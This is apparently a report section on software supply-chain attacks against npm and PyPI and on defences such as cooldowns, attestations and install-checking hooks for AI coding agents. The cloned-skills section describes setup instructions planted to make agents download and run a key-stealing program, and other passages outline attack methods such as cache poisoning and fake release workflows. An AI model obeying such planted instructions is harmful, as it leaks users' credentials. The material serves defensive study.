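Faster removal helps more against a worm than against an ordinary poisoned release. Suppose each infected maintainer passes the worm to an average of 1.6 others before registries remove the packages. The tenth generation then contains about 110 maintainers, and later generations are larger still. If registries remove packages twice as fast and the average falls to 0.8, the worm dies out after infecting about five maintainers in total. These rates are invented, but any change that brings the average below one makes the worm die out.

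Removing the packages doesn't recover the stolen keys. GitHub warns that attackers can save some of the keys and start a new campaign weeks or months later. Variants of the worm have also kept appearing. In August 2026, one called ChainDrop infected more than 400 npm packages with over two billion monthly installs, according to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026). On the same day, TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gave a much higher count.

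### Installs an hour times hours live

The number of downloads of a poisoned release is roughly the package's usual installs per hour, times the hours the release is available, times the share of installs that fetch the newest version. PyPI has published enough data about one incident to check this estimate.

In March 2026, attackers used a token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner, to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library for connecting programs to AI models. The versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, according to PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM and Telnyx (2026). LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, or roughly 258,000 in that time. PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, about 46% of that number. The other installs presumably came from projects that were set to install an older version.

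That 46% is p, more than 200 times the break-even share of 0.2% in the earlier example. At 50 cents per install, the attackers would have earned about $60,000. This estimate is probably too high, because automated builds may have downloaded LiteLLM many times on the same systems, and stealing the same key twice doesn't double its value.

PyPI received its first report after 79 minutes and quarantined the release 72 minutes later. If downloads came in steadily, quarantining it at the first report would have prevented about 56,000 of them. Telnyx, a package attacked in the same campaign, was quarantined after 3 hours and 42 minutes.

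The same calculation gives very different results for other packages. The last column counts every install as a download of the malicious version, so the true numbers were probably lower.

| Packages | Usual downloads an hour | Time available | Downloads in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| chalk, debug and others | 12 million | about 2 hours | 24 million |
| LiteLLM | 102,000 | 2 hours 32 minutes | 258,000 |
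| `agent-framework` | 260 | about 45 minutes | 200 |

The attack in the last row targeted people who build agents. On 17 November 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of `agent-framework`, the PyPI package for Microsoft's Agent Framework, 33 minutes apart. The code ran every time Python started and stole keys for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for automated builds. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* warns that even 45 minutes matters for a package with about 190,000 downloads a month. At that rate, 45 minutes means about 200 downloads. The attack could still have been profitable, because a company's build system often holds keys worth far more than 50 cents.

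### How quickly registries remove malware

PyPI (2025) processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025. It handled 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day, and the slowest took four days. These times exclude the period before anyone reported the package, which for LiteLLM was about half of the total time.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) says that people catch most malicious packages in their first 24 hours. GitHub cites a review of 21 well-known attacks between 2018 and 2026, in which several popular packages, including axios and ua-parser-js, were malicious for only a few hours.

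All these figures leave out malware that nobody has found, so the true average is longer. They are also weak evidence about marketplaces that fewer people watch, and one attacker's results in July 2026 suggest that the difference can be large.

### Skills that turned malicious later

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who copied the project behind Paperclip, an AI tool, including its skills, and published the copy under a similar name. By 5 July, the copied skills had appeared on skills.sh, a marketplace run by Vercel. They were still harmless then, and one already showed 2,264 installs. On 11 July, the attacker added setup instructions that told agents to download and run a program that stole keys.

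The skills stayed up until 2 August, 22 days later. During that time the same attacker published two PyPI packages with similar malware. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, but PyPI recorded downloads of both until 26 July. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity, so the skills stayed up that long because nobody had reported them earlier.

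By the end, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs across the whole family of skills. Zenity stresses that this isn't the number of people who installed them. Individual skills had nearly 300,000 installs each, and an early listing included six skills, so the total may largely reflect about 300,000 installs of the same set. Some of those could be one user's agent reinstalling the set in a fresh sandbox. The attacker may also have inflated the counts, as O'Reilly did on ClawHub. Thousands of installs in three days for an unknown copy of a project are suspicious in themselves.

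Not every install ran the malware, either. The harmful command was in a separate file, and the skills' instructions were to open it only when an agent needed to install or start Paperclip. The number of machines that lost keys is unknown, and 1.7 million is a poor estimate of it.

Early users may have escaped because they installed the harmless version. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) traced how skills spread between GitHub projects and found that only 20.9% of copies followed a later edit of the original. This protects people who copied a skill before it turned malicious, but it also means that deleting or fixing a malicious skill leaves most existing copies unchanged. For skills, T can therefore continue long after the marketplace has acted.

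### Whether agents install new versions sooner

If agents fetched new releases sooner than people do, each hour before a poisoned release is removed would be worth more to an attacker. There is very little evidence that they do. PyPI's download count for LiteLLM doesn't separate agents from people, and neither do the other accounts of these attacks.

BestHub's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes* offers one suggestive anecdote. A plugin for the coding tool Cursor reconnected and automatically downloaded LiteLLM and 77 other packages six minutes after a malicious version of LiteLLM came out. The plugin fetched the latest version when it started, so no model chose the malicious one. BestHub's figures for the length of the attack and the number of downloads conflict with PyPI's.

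The version tests described earlier suggest that agents that let their tools find the newest release are exposed when that release is poisoned, while models that write old version numbers from memory avoid it by accident.

An agent's working environment may affect which package versions it installs more than its own choices do. An agent that starts every task in a fresh sandbox may get a different version each time unless the project has a lock file, which records exact versions and checksums. PyPI recommends lock files for this reason. A fair comparison between agents and people would require data on the age of each version they install in similar projects.

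### What a cooldown avoids

A cooldown is a rule that a new version may not be installed until it has been public for a set time. Waiting d days avoids every attack that ends within d days. If an attack lasts longer, users are exposed only for the remaining T − d days, so the number of malicious installs is

λ·p·max(0, T − d)

A three-day cooldown would have protected everyone who used it from the LiteLLM attack. If malware stays up for 22 days, as the cloned skills did, a three-day cooldown would still leave 19 days of exposure, and a seven-day cooldown would leave 15.

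The waiting time has to restart whenever the content changes. The cloned skills had already been listed for six days when they turned malicious, so a rule based on listing age would have given almost no protection. Numbered versions make this easier for packages, but PyPI used to let maintainers add files to old versions. It now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to LinuxBot's repost of *PyPI now rejects new files after 14 days*. Without this limit, an attacker with a stolen token could poison a version that people had trusted for years.

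Cooldowns used to be rare. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates. Dependabot gained a cooldown setting in July 2025, and by the end of April 2026 only 135 of the projects (9%) had used it. The most common delay was seven days.

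None of the 135 projects that adopted a cooldown gave it up completely, so the low adoption rate is probably due more to inattention than to bad experiences. In 43 of the 75 cases where security was the only stated reason for adopting one, the maintainers were responding to a warning from an automated checker. Defaults should therefore reach many more projects than advice does. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced that, from 14 July 2026, Dependabot would by default wait three days before proposing a version update.

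However, Dependabot delays only its own proposals. An agent that runs an install command can still get a version published a minute ago, unless the package manager has a cooldown too. npm added one in February 2026, according to Socket (2026), and several other package managers have similar settings. PyPI recommends setting the cooldown for the whole machine so that it applies to every install. It then works even if the agent checks nothing. But an agent, like a person, can turn it off by adding one option to the command.

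npm also applies a waiting period to accounts. Since June 2026, high-impact accounts can't publish for 72 hours after someone changes their email address or uses a recovery code, as GitHub explains. This gives the real owner time to notice a theft before the attacker can release anything.

An attacker can respond to cooldowns by hiding code that does nothing for the first week. GitHub concedes that cooldowns do little against such dormant backdoors. Waiting still increases the attacker's risk of being caught, because the maintainer may notice an unfamiliar release and researchers have longer to inspect it.

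### If everybody waits

One objection to cooldowns is that someone has to install a malicious release before anyone can discover it. If everybody waits three days, the attack may just start three days later.

The LiteLLM case partly supports this objection. PyPI received 13 reports from users, and Callum McMahon, one of the people who discovered the malware, noticed it because it made a computer almost unusable (InfoQ, 2026). BestHub attributes this to a mistake in the malware, which kept starting new copies of itself. Without this mistake, the malware might have gone unnoticed for longer.

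But security companies and researchers can find malware without anyone falling victim to it. They download new packages and inspect them without running them on a machine that holds real keys. Amazon's scanner and an independent researcher reported the first of the Paperclip attacker's PyPI packages. npm now scans new packages before anyone can install them, which usually takes about five minutes, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). npm can then block a package or hold it for human review.

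How well npm's pre-publication malware scanning works is uncertain. In *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?*, OpenSourceMalware welcomes the change but says GitHub's existing technology misses a lot of malware, and asks why running it earlier would help. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that in September 2026, four npm releases got past the scan with a version of Shai-Hulud that researchers had already documented. But Aikido detected them, which is a good reason to give several independent scanners time to check new releases.

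Even if everybody waits, a cooldown should prevent some attacks. Suppose scanners find 80% of poisoned releases within three days, and only victims can discover the rest. A universal three-day cooldown would then prevent 80% of the attacks and delay the other 20%. If scanners found nothing, the cooldown would delay the attacks without reducing the number of victims. The benefit therefore depends on scanners, but the objection doesn't show that waiting makes malware more successful.

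Some people will always install new versions immediately, and the rest will wait for different lengths of time. This makes it more likely that someone will discover a poisoned release, although the first users bear more of the risk.

### Security fixes that arrive late

Cooldowns also delay good releases, which is a stronger argument against them. If a new version fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, a week-long cooldown gives them another week to exploit it. For this reason, some maintainers in Tanaka and colleagues' study exempted security-critical packages, such as cryptographic libraries.

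Dependabot and its rival Renovate skip the cooldown for security updates by default. They can't identify a security fix that the maintainer hasn't announced, so that update waits like any other. A cooldown in the package manager may also hold back an announced fix until someone overrides the cooldown, so PyPI recommends combining cooldowns with a vulnerability scanner.

The safest exception to a cooldown for agents would cover one named version with a published security advisory. An agent that turns off the whole cooldown to get one fix also lets in new versions of every other package it installs. It also shouldn't rely on a release's description to decide that an update is urgent, because an attacker can write the description of a poisoned release.

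Most projects would lose little by waiting a few days before installing a new release. An agent that reliably installed three-day-old versions would usually get security fixes much sooner than one that relied on its training data to choose versions.

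## Signals that cost more to fake

A cooldown relies on other people to find a malicious release in time. An agent could also examine the evidence that comes with a release, but this helps only if attackers can't easily produce the same evidence. The usefulness of each kind of evidence depends on what it proves, how hard it is to fake, how hard it is to check, and how many packages have it.

The time it takes to check a package matters because agents install so many. Adebayo (2026) cites figures from Bloom Security, which studied agents in dozens of organisations, in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*. Agents installed about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and up to about 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. At five minutes each, a person would need about 29 hours a month to check 350 packages, so a program has to do most of the checking.

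| Signal | What it proves | Cost to fake | Cost to check | Packages that have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Someone with a particular key signed the file | Nothing with a new key, a break-in for the real one | Almost nothing, if the expected key is known | All on npm, nearly all on Maven Central |
| Provenance attestation | Which repository and workflow built the file | Nothing from the attacker's own repository, a break-in for someone else's | Almost nothing, if the expected repository is known | 2.0% to 6.6% per registry, about half of popular, active npm packages |
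| Trusted publishing | The upload came from a workflow the project registered | The same as for an attestation | Almost nothing, because the registry does it | More than 50,000 PyPI projects |
| Package age | When the package first appeared | Waiting, or taking over an old package | One lookup | All |
| Independent code audit | A named reviewer accepted this version | Fooling or corrupting the reviewer | One lookup, if an audit exists | Probably few |
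| Reproducible build | The file matches the public source code | Hiding the malicious code in the public source | A full rebuild of every version | About 27% on npm and 32% on PyPI in one test |
| Scorecard | The repository follows certain security practices | Probably a few hours of an agent's work | An automated scan | Any public GitHub project can get a score |
| Dependence by established projects | Other maintainers chose the package | Persuading or hijacking one of them | A lookup, plus a judgement of who is established | Mostly well-known packages |

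### How an attestation works

A signature proves different things depending on whose key made it. npm signs every release with its own key, which shows that the file came from npm but not who wrote it, so malicious releases carry valid npm signatures too. Maven Central, the main Java registry, requires a signature from the publisher. Rust's package manager has no built-in signing, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026).

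A provenance attestation contains more information, and usually no maintainer has to look after a key. On GitHub, the process works like this:

1. The maintainer starts a release, and GitHub runs the project's release workflow, a file of build instructions.
2. GitHub gives that run a short-lived token naming the repository, the workflow file, the branch or tag (labels for versions of the source code), and the commit.
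3. Sigstore, a public signing service, accepts the token and issues a short-lived certificate with the same details.
4. The workflow signs a statement that includes the package file's checksum, and a public log keeps a permanent record of the signature.
5. The registry verifies the attestation when the workflow uploads the package.
6. The installer verifies it again, recalculates the checksum, and compares the repository in the certificate with the one it expects.

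PyPI rejects attestations that fail the fifth step. It used to accept signatures made with maintainers' own keys, but PyPI (2024) found that neither it nor its users could verify many of them. The sixth step is up to whoever installs the package, and none of the agents in Shan's trials attempted it.

Trusted publishing uses the same kind of token to control uploads. The maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish the package. If a build's token matches, the registry exchanges it for short-lived permission to publish, as Datadog Security Labs explains. The project no longer needs to store a permanent npm token, one of the credentials that worms like Shai-Hulud steal.

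*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks that used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases. Attackers published 20 of these with only a stolen token. npm would have refused such uploads if the projects had turned on its option to reject tokens. The option would not have stopped any of the other 21, because those attackers had taken over a maintainer's registry account.

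### Why a valid attestation isn't enough

An attacker can create a GitHub project, add code that steals keys, and publish the package with a valid attestation in which every detail is true. According to Sigstore, PyPI projects that use trusted publishing and the standard GitHub workflow get attestations by default, so producing one takes almost no effort. It takes attackers no more effort than it takes honest maintainers, and in Spence's model such a signal can't separate the two groups.

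It's much harder for an attacker to get an attestation that names someone else's repository than one that names their own, because it usually requires breaking into the project or its build system. The protection therefore comes from comparing the named repository with the expected one. Checking only that an attestation exists adds very little protection.

Since November 2025, the package manager pnpm has had an optional setting that blocks a release if the package's previous releases came with stronger evidence. It ranks trusted publishing above an attestation and an attestation above nothing, but doesn't compare repositories. When Santos-Grueiro replayed the 41 malicious releases, assuming they had no attestations, the setting caught 17. The attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past it by adding evidence, and for 13 of the 15, an attestation from any repository they controlled would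 have been enough.

The setting also blocks some legitimate releases. Among the 1,000 most popular npm packages, it stopped the latest version of 16 from installing, and 14 of these failures came from a single release of `semver`, a tool for comparing version numbers. A maintainer had published that release by hand, without an attestation, to get a security fix to people on an older version.

A stricter installer could compare each release's signer with those of earlier releases. Comparing every detail would have raised an alarm for 75.8% of the 165 packages with at least two releases signed this way. Most of these alarms would have been false, because certificates include the branch or tag and many projects create a new tag for each release. Ignoring branches and tags would have reduced the share to 13.9%, but it would also have hidden the only detail that revealed an attack on Red Hat.

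### Malicious releases with valid attestations

On 1 June 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) reports that someone used a maintainer's GitHub account to add a fake release workflow on temporary branches, one of which existed for about a second. npm's trusted publishing checks the organisation, the repository, the workflow's filename and, optionally, the name of a protected environment, but not the branch, so the fake workflow only needed the right filename.

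The project protected its main branch against unreviewed changes, but the attacker never touched that branch. The packages' attestations were valid but named the temporary branch, which an installer could have recognised as unusual. BoostSecurity recommends publishing only from an environment that GitHub restricts to protected branches. Outsiders can't see the registry's settings, so BoostSecurity inferred from the attack that Red Hat's project had no such restriction.

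Checking the branch wouldn't have helped in the May 2026 attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, because the malicious releases came from the project's real release workflow on its main branch. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321*, the attacker exploited a workflow that ran code from outsiders' pull requests, planted files in a cache that the release build later used, and read the publishing token from the build machine's memory. The attacker published two malicious versions of each affected package. Security Boulevard (2026) reports that the attack hit 42 packages and that publishing took less than seven minutes in total. TanStack learned of the attack from outside researchers, not from its own monitoring, according to InfoQ (2026).

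npm's trusted publishing also had a flaw that attackers could exploit without stealing any credentials. Bloom Security, which discovered it and named it SlugFest, found that npm identified a trusted repository by its name instead of its permanent ID. Names on GitHub can change hands after an owner renames or deletes an account, so the danger was presumably that an attacker could register an abandoned name that a package still trusted. The attacker's new repository would then have had permission to publish that package.

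Bloom found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages. GitHub released a fix on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom's report. The packages had just over 10 million downloads in total, an average of about 7,000 each, so most were probably obscure. Bloom says it blocked a customer's agent from installing one of them. That shows an agent can choose such a package, but not that the package contained malware.

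Attacks through a project's own trusted publisher are still a small share of the total. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages published this way, about 3% of the 4,229 malicious versions in a census of attacks on existing packages from April 2023 to September 2026. The share is low partly because only 17.5% of the attacked packages had an attestation or a trusted publisher before the attack, and it will probably rise as more projects adopt them and attackers have fewer permanent tokens to steal.

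### How many packages have attestations

Adoption is low across whole registries but much higher among widely used packages. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) checked the latest releases on npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems and found provenance records for between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. Santos-Grueiro found attestations on 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones, but included only packages with at least four releases since April 2024. Only about one in seven random candidates across the registries released that often, which largely explains the gap between the two studies.

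On PyPI, 40% of the packages in three of Santos-Grueiro's samples had an attestation on at least one release. These samples deliberately included many popular and frequently updated packages, so the share for all of PyPI is much lower. Adoption has grown quickly. When PyPI introduced attestations in November 2024, Sigstore counted them on just over 5% of the 360 most popular projects. More than 19,000 projects had a trusted publisher at that time, according to Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024), and PyPI reported more than 50,000 by the end of 2025. More than 20% of the files uploaded in 2025 came through trusted publishing.

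An agent that required attestations would have trouble even with popular packages, because installing one usually also installs its dependencies. Suppose an install involves ten packages, each with a 51.4% chance of having an attestation. If those chances were independent, only about one install in 780 would have attestations for all ten packages. Packages from the same project tend to adopt attestations together, so the real share is probably higher, but most installs would still include at least one package without an attestation.

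An attestation can also make other signals harder to fake. An attacker can link a package to someone else's famous GitHub project so that it appears to have that project's stars, but an attestation from the attacker's own repository would show that the package came from somewhere else. An agent should therefore check that a package came from the linked project before considering that project's stars, age or security practices.

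### Rebuilding a package from its source

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, tools and instructions gets exactly the same file. A matching rebuild shows that nobody added anything between the public source and the published package. The TanStack releases should have failed this test, since the malicious code apparently came from a poisoned cache and not from the commit named in the attestation. A rebuild can't expose malicious code that is already in the public source, but an attacker who puts it there has to hide it from anyone who reads the code.

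Most registries don't record how a maintainer built each package, so Solarin and colleagues' program works out the source version, tools and build commands from public information, rebuilds the package and compares it with the published one. The two match if their files are identical or differ only in details that don't affect the code, such as timestamps and documentation.

Among npm packages without attestations, the program finished rebuilding 50.9%, and 52.9% of those rebuilds matched, so it verified about 27% of the packages it tried. It verified 32% on PyPI, 56% on RubyGems and 65% on crates.io, where packages include a record of their source version. These figures leave out packages with no link to a public repository, so the shares for whole registries are lower.

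A failed match is weak evidence of an attack. Nearly half of the finished npm rebuilds in that group didn't match, and the analysis of failures found ordinary causes, such as a newer version of a build tool. An agent that treated every mismatch as malware would raise too many false alarms.

Attestations help only a little with rebuilding packages. Packages with attestations matched more often when rebuilt, but mainly because their projects had more orderly build processes. Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same packages with and without the information in the attestations, and found that using it raised the share they could verify by at most 3.6 percentage points.

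Rebuilding every package would be too slow for most agents, but one organisation can do it and publish the results for everyone. Google's OSS Rebuild does this for selected popular packages. In a comparison of 600 popular packages, half of which OSS Rebuild didn't support, it verified 26%, while Solarin and colleagues' program verified 55%.

### Audits, good practices and dependents

An independent audit is among the hardest signals to fake because it examines the code itself, not the project's reputation. An attacker has to hide malicious code from a skilled auditor or find a dishonest one. But audits are expensive for honest projects, and each covers only one version. Cargo Vet, a tool for Rust, lets organisations such as Google and Mozilla share their audits, so one audit can serve many users. An agent can also do a rough audit itself, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in Bagmar and Saraf's tests.

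OpenSSF Scorecard assesses how a repository is maintained rather than reading all its code. Its checks cover automated tests, mandatory code review, tools that update dependencies, and known vulnerabilities, among other things. An attacker's agent could make a new project pass most of these checks. Mandatory review is harder to fake, but an attacker with two accounts can use one to approve changes made by the other.

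Evidence on what Scorecard predicts is mixed. Albrecht and Reitmann (2026), in *DCI*, cite one study in which it identified vulnerable projects with 78% accuracy, and another in which each additional point in a project's score was associated with 0.5 more known vulnerabilities. According to the second study, this is because projects with good practices are more popular, so more people look for their flaws. Both studies concern accidental vulnerabilities, so they provide little evidence about how well Scorecard detects malicious projects.

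Established projects that depend on a package are a useful signal because their maintainers have something to lose from a bad choice. The number of dependents means little by itself, since an attacker can publish a hundred packages that all depend on the malicious one. Even a respected project can depend on a malicious package. In the 2018 attack on event-stream, a popular npm package, a stranger added a malicious dependency after the original maintainer handed over the project. The signal is also weaker if several maintainers let the same model choose their dependencies.

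### Putting a price on assumptions

None of these signals is sufficient alone, so researchers have tried to combine them. Hassnain, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Cargo Sherlock*, present a tool that treats trust in a Rust package as a set of assumptions, each with a price. It looks for the cheapest set from which it logically follows that the package is safe:

trust cost = the smallest total price of any set of assumptions that implies "this package is safe"

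In their example, a developer wants to use a text-searching package by Alice, which depends on a package by Bob. The main choices are:

| Argument | Assumptions and prices | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | Alice's package is safe (100) | 100 |
| Popularity | It has many downloads (30), and many downloads would make it safe (20) | 50 |
| Authors | Alice is trustworthy (20), Bob is trustworthy (5), Bob's trustworthiness makes his package safe (10), and Alice's trustworthiness plus a safe dependency makes her package safe (10) | 45 |

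The tool reports a trust cost of 45 and lists the assumptions behind it, so the developer can reject any that seem unreasonable. It calculates a separate cost for distrusting the package from evidence such as known vulnerabilities. It then combines the two costs into a label from "safe" to "critical".

The default cost of trusting a package is 5 if the trust is based on a well-known author or an audit of the same version, and 20 if it is based on an audit of an earlier version. The cost is 25 to 100 for download counts and 20 to 100 for GitHub stars and forks, with lower costs for more popular packages. Hassnain and colleagues chose these defaults by trial and error, and users can change them.

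The trust costs reflect how reasonable each assumption seems, not how much an attacker would have to spend to fake it. A package with enough stars and forks can get a trust cost of 20, the same as one with an audited earlier version, although stars are for sale and a favourable audit is much harder to get. Because the tool uses the argument with the lowest trust cost, an attacker has to fake only one. An attacker who takes over a trusted author's account may also inherit the trust cost of 5.

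Hassnain and colleagues tested the tool on imitations of the 100 most downloaded Rust packages, giving each copy a new name, an unknown author and only 171 downloads. The tool labeled most of the copies "critical" and 73% of the originals "safe". But it also labeled 25 copies "safe", probably because neither they nor their dependencies did anything risky, such as accessing files. Those labels may have been correct, since the copies contained no malware, but a real attacker could add some in a later version. The test also didn't include inflated download counts or bought stars, which would have made the copies look safer.

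### Costly signals or merely many

Albrecht and Reitmann's Dependency Confidence Index (DCI) instead uses a weighted average of nine factors to produce a score between 0 and 1. The factors are security, code quality, documentation, licence, development process, project health, release frequency, dependency management and reputation. The weights come from a survey in which ten developers judged the factors' relative importance. The index is practical because it collects evidence that is normally spread across several tools.

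For 92 popular Python packages, the index had a correlation of about 0.4 with Scorecard. This is weak support because the index takes some of its data from Scorecard, so some correlation is expected. Running the index twice on some of the packages gave identical scores, which shows consistency but not accuracy. The pilot covered only popular packages, so it can't show whether the index separates malicious packages from honest ones. Albrecht and Reitmann present it as an aid to review, not as a guarantee of safety.

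An attacker with an agent can easily satisfy several of the nine factors by having it write documentation, add a licence, tidy the code and publish regular updates. A new malicious package may also look secure if nobody has found anything wrong with it yet. Measuring nine factors makes the score a more complete measure of honest projects, but doesn't necessarily make it much harder to fake.

Suppose a score weights ten signals equally and accepts any package that has seven of them. If eight signals cost $10 each to fake and the other two cost $5,000 each, an attacker can pass for $70. Adding ten more $10 signals and requiring 14 out of 20 raises the cost to only $140. Making one of the $5,000 signals mandatory raises it to at least $5,000, ten times what the rehearsed attack earned in the earlier example, but also rejects every honest package without that signal. If the signal were an attestation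 from the expected repository, the rule would currently reject more than 93% of the packages on each of the four registries.

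## Checks enforced by harnesses and registries

A signal that costs $5,000 to fake stops an attacker only if someone checks it before installing the package. Agents rarely do this on their own, so *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* concludes that verification has to be part of the harness. A program in the harness can run before every install command, whereas a model may not check every time.

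The difference matters because attackers need few successes. If a model catches a bad package in 93% of decisions, the attacker still succeeds in 7%, which is 35 times the break-even share of 0.2% in the earlier example. A program that always blocks the attack reduces the attacker's share to zero, but it fails every time against an attack it doesn't cover.

### Asking the model to be careful

Bagmar and Saraf first tested security instructions against two attacks. In one, a project's dependency list named an untrusted registry. In the other, it named a package version with a known vulnerability. They added increasingly specific instructions to the request and ran each combination of attack and instructions 15 times, five times with each of three OpenAI models in Codex CLI.

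| Instruction | Untrusted registry caught | Vulnerable version caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Be careful about security | 33% | 0% |
| Verify package names and sources | 87% | 0% |
| Flag any registry other than PyPI | 93% | 0% |

None of these instructions mentioned versions. When Bagmar and Saraf told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check every version for known vulnerabilities, it refused the vulnerable version in 10 of 10 runs, up from 2 of 10. The model could recognise a vulnerable version but didn't reliably check for one unless asked, so whoever writes the instructions has to foresee each kind of attack.

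Asking an agent to check a package after installation can also expose malware, but too late to stop it from stealing keys. In another test, Sonnet installed a malicious package in all ten runs, then identified it in all ten when the user asked for a quick security review. Such a review can still prompt users to replace their keys.

### A program that checks every install

Bagmar and Saraf also wrote a hook for Claude Code. A hook is a program that the harness runs automatically at a fixed point, in this case before each command. Theirs is about 400 lines of Python and blocks an install if it finds any of these problems:

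- a name that is nearly identical to a popular package's name
- a name that isn't on PyPI
- a package first published less than 30 days ago
- a registry that isn't on a short trusted list
- an untrusted registry hidden in a requirements file
- a setting that changes where the installer looks for packages
- a version with a known vulnerability that a later version fixes

The hook caught 10 of the 11 attacks tested, including the vulnerable versions that every agent had installed. It missed the error message that recommended a package, because the package was real and only the source of the recommendation was suspicious. Every agent had refused to install that package, so no attack got past both the hook and the agents.

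Bagmar and Saraf designed the hook for the same scenarios they tested it on, so these results don't show how it would do against unfamiliar attacks. The hook also reads only the install command, so it misses tools that take package names from a project file. A production version would need to check every package the installer is about to download. It should also compare a registry's whole domain name with the trusted list, because the published outline accepts any address that contains a trusted name.

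The name and source checks wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded PyPI packages, including `tomli`, which is one letter away from `toml`. At that rate, a developer with 350 installs a month, the most Bloom Security reported for a developer's computer, would see about two false alarms a month. The true number is probably higher, because less popular packages are more likely to be new or to resemble a famous name. If the hook stopped one install in ten, the same developer would see 35 alarms a month and might stop reading them.

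### YUL

YUL, which Sharma and colleagues published in November 2026, is a hook that checks versions. It runs when an agent edits a file that lists dependencies or runs a command that specifies a version. YUL looks up the newest release in the registry and blocks the change if the agent chose an older one, set a range that excludes the newest one, or named a package that doesn't exist. For example, if the agent writes NumPy 1.26.4, YUL blocks the edit and returns the current version, 2.5.4. YUL then checks the agent's next attempt too.

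Reading the files lets YUL cover GitHub Actions, which have no install command for the other hook to intercept. Sharma and colleagues repeated their 60 tasks three times with YUL on. Claude Opus 5.5 first wrote an outdated version in 42 runs, 39 of which ended with the newest release. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 runs, 52 of which ended with the newest release.

Two of the five failures came from a part of Rust's project files that YUL doesn't read, and one from a deliberate choice of an older, compatible version. In the other two, DeepSeek did not trust the correction. It treated YUL's messages as a possible attack in 11 runs altogether, because YUL recommended releases newer than DeepSeek's training data. Sharma and colleagues point out that Claude Code instructs its model to treat hook messages as coming from the user, while OpenCode presented YUL's message as an error with no named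 sender. That may explain why Opus never objected, but the two tests used different models as well as different harnesses. DeepSeek's caution was reasonable, since an attacker could plant a similar message. Harnesses should therefore make clear which messages come from their own checks.

A bigger problem is that YUL always requires the newest release. During the LiteLLM attack, the newest release was malicious, so YUL would have rejected the safe version and recommended the malicious one. A better rule would require the newest release that has passed a waiting period, with an exception for security fixes.

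### A procedure for adding a dependency

The following procedure combines these checks with the evidence on signals and cooldowns. Nobody has tested it as a whole. The harness would enforce steps 2 to 6 for every package in the resolved set, including dependencies the agent never named.

1. Do without the package if the standard library, an existing dependency or a few lines of code can do the job.
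2. Look for it on the organisation's approved list. Approval settles the name and the registry but not the version, so the later checks still apply.
3. Verify the name, source and origin. The name should come from the user, the project or official documentation, and shouldn't closely resemble a more popular one. The registry should be one that the organisation has chosen. Any attestation should name the expected repository, and a package whose earlier releases had attestations shouldn't suddenly lack one.
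4. Choose the newest version that has been public for at least three days and has no known vulnerability. Allow a newer one only if a published security advisory names it as the fix.
5. Install that exact version in a sandbox that contains no keys and can reach only the registry. Run the functions that the project will use, and stop if the package looks for keys, contacts other servers or starts unexpected programs.
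6. Ask a person if a specific doubt remains, and explain the doubt instead of just showing the command. Add the answer to the approved list.

If the package passes, the harness records its version and checksum in the lock file, so that later installs get the same file.

The table follows two packages through these steps. The first is `tomli`, which reads settings files in the TOML format. The second is LiteLLM 1.82.7, one of the malicious versions from March 2026, as it stood half an hour after publication. The details of the projects are invented.

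| Step | `tomli` | LiteLLM 1.82.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do without | The project has to run on Python 3.10, whose standard library can't read TOML | The project has to connect to many AI providers |
| 2. Approved list | Not listed | Listed |
| 3. Name, source, origin | Correct registry, but the name resembles `toml` | Correct name and registry |
| 4. Version | Picks a release from last month | Rejects 1.82.7 as too new and picks an older, safe release |
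| 5. Sandbox | Reads files and does nothing suspicious | The older release does nothing suspicious |
| 6. Ask a person | Someone confirms that `tomli` is the intended package | No question needed |

The harmless package takes more human effort than the malicious one. Step 4 stops the attack without anyone having to recognise it, because PyPI removes the malicious release long before the three days are over.

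Without the waiting period, protection would depend entirely on the sandbox. *Preflight* (Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) tests a tool that does much of step 5. The tool identifies which of a package's functions a program uses, has a model write short tests that call them, runs the tests in a sandbox and, where possible, compares the package's behaviour with that of an earlier version. It flagged the malicious package in four of five cases, which covered four real attacks (the LiteLLM attack was tried with two different programs). It raised no false alarms on 100 harmless packages.

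The missed case was a program that used LiteLLM only to send requests and never started its proxy server, which contained the malicious code. The verdict was right for the program as written, but anyone who later started the proxy server would have run the malware. Jandali and colleagues tie each verdict to one version of the program and its dependencies, so a change to either requires a new test.

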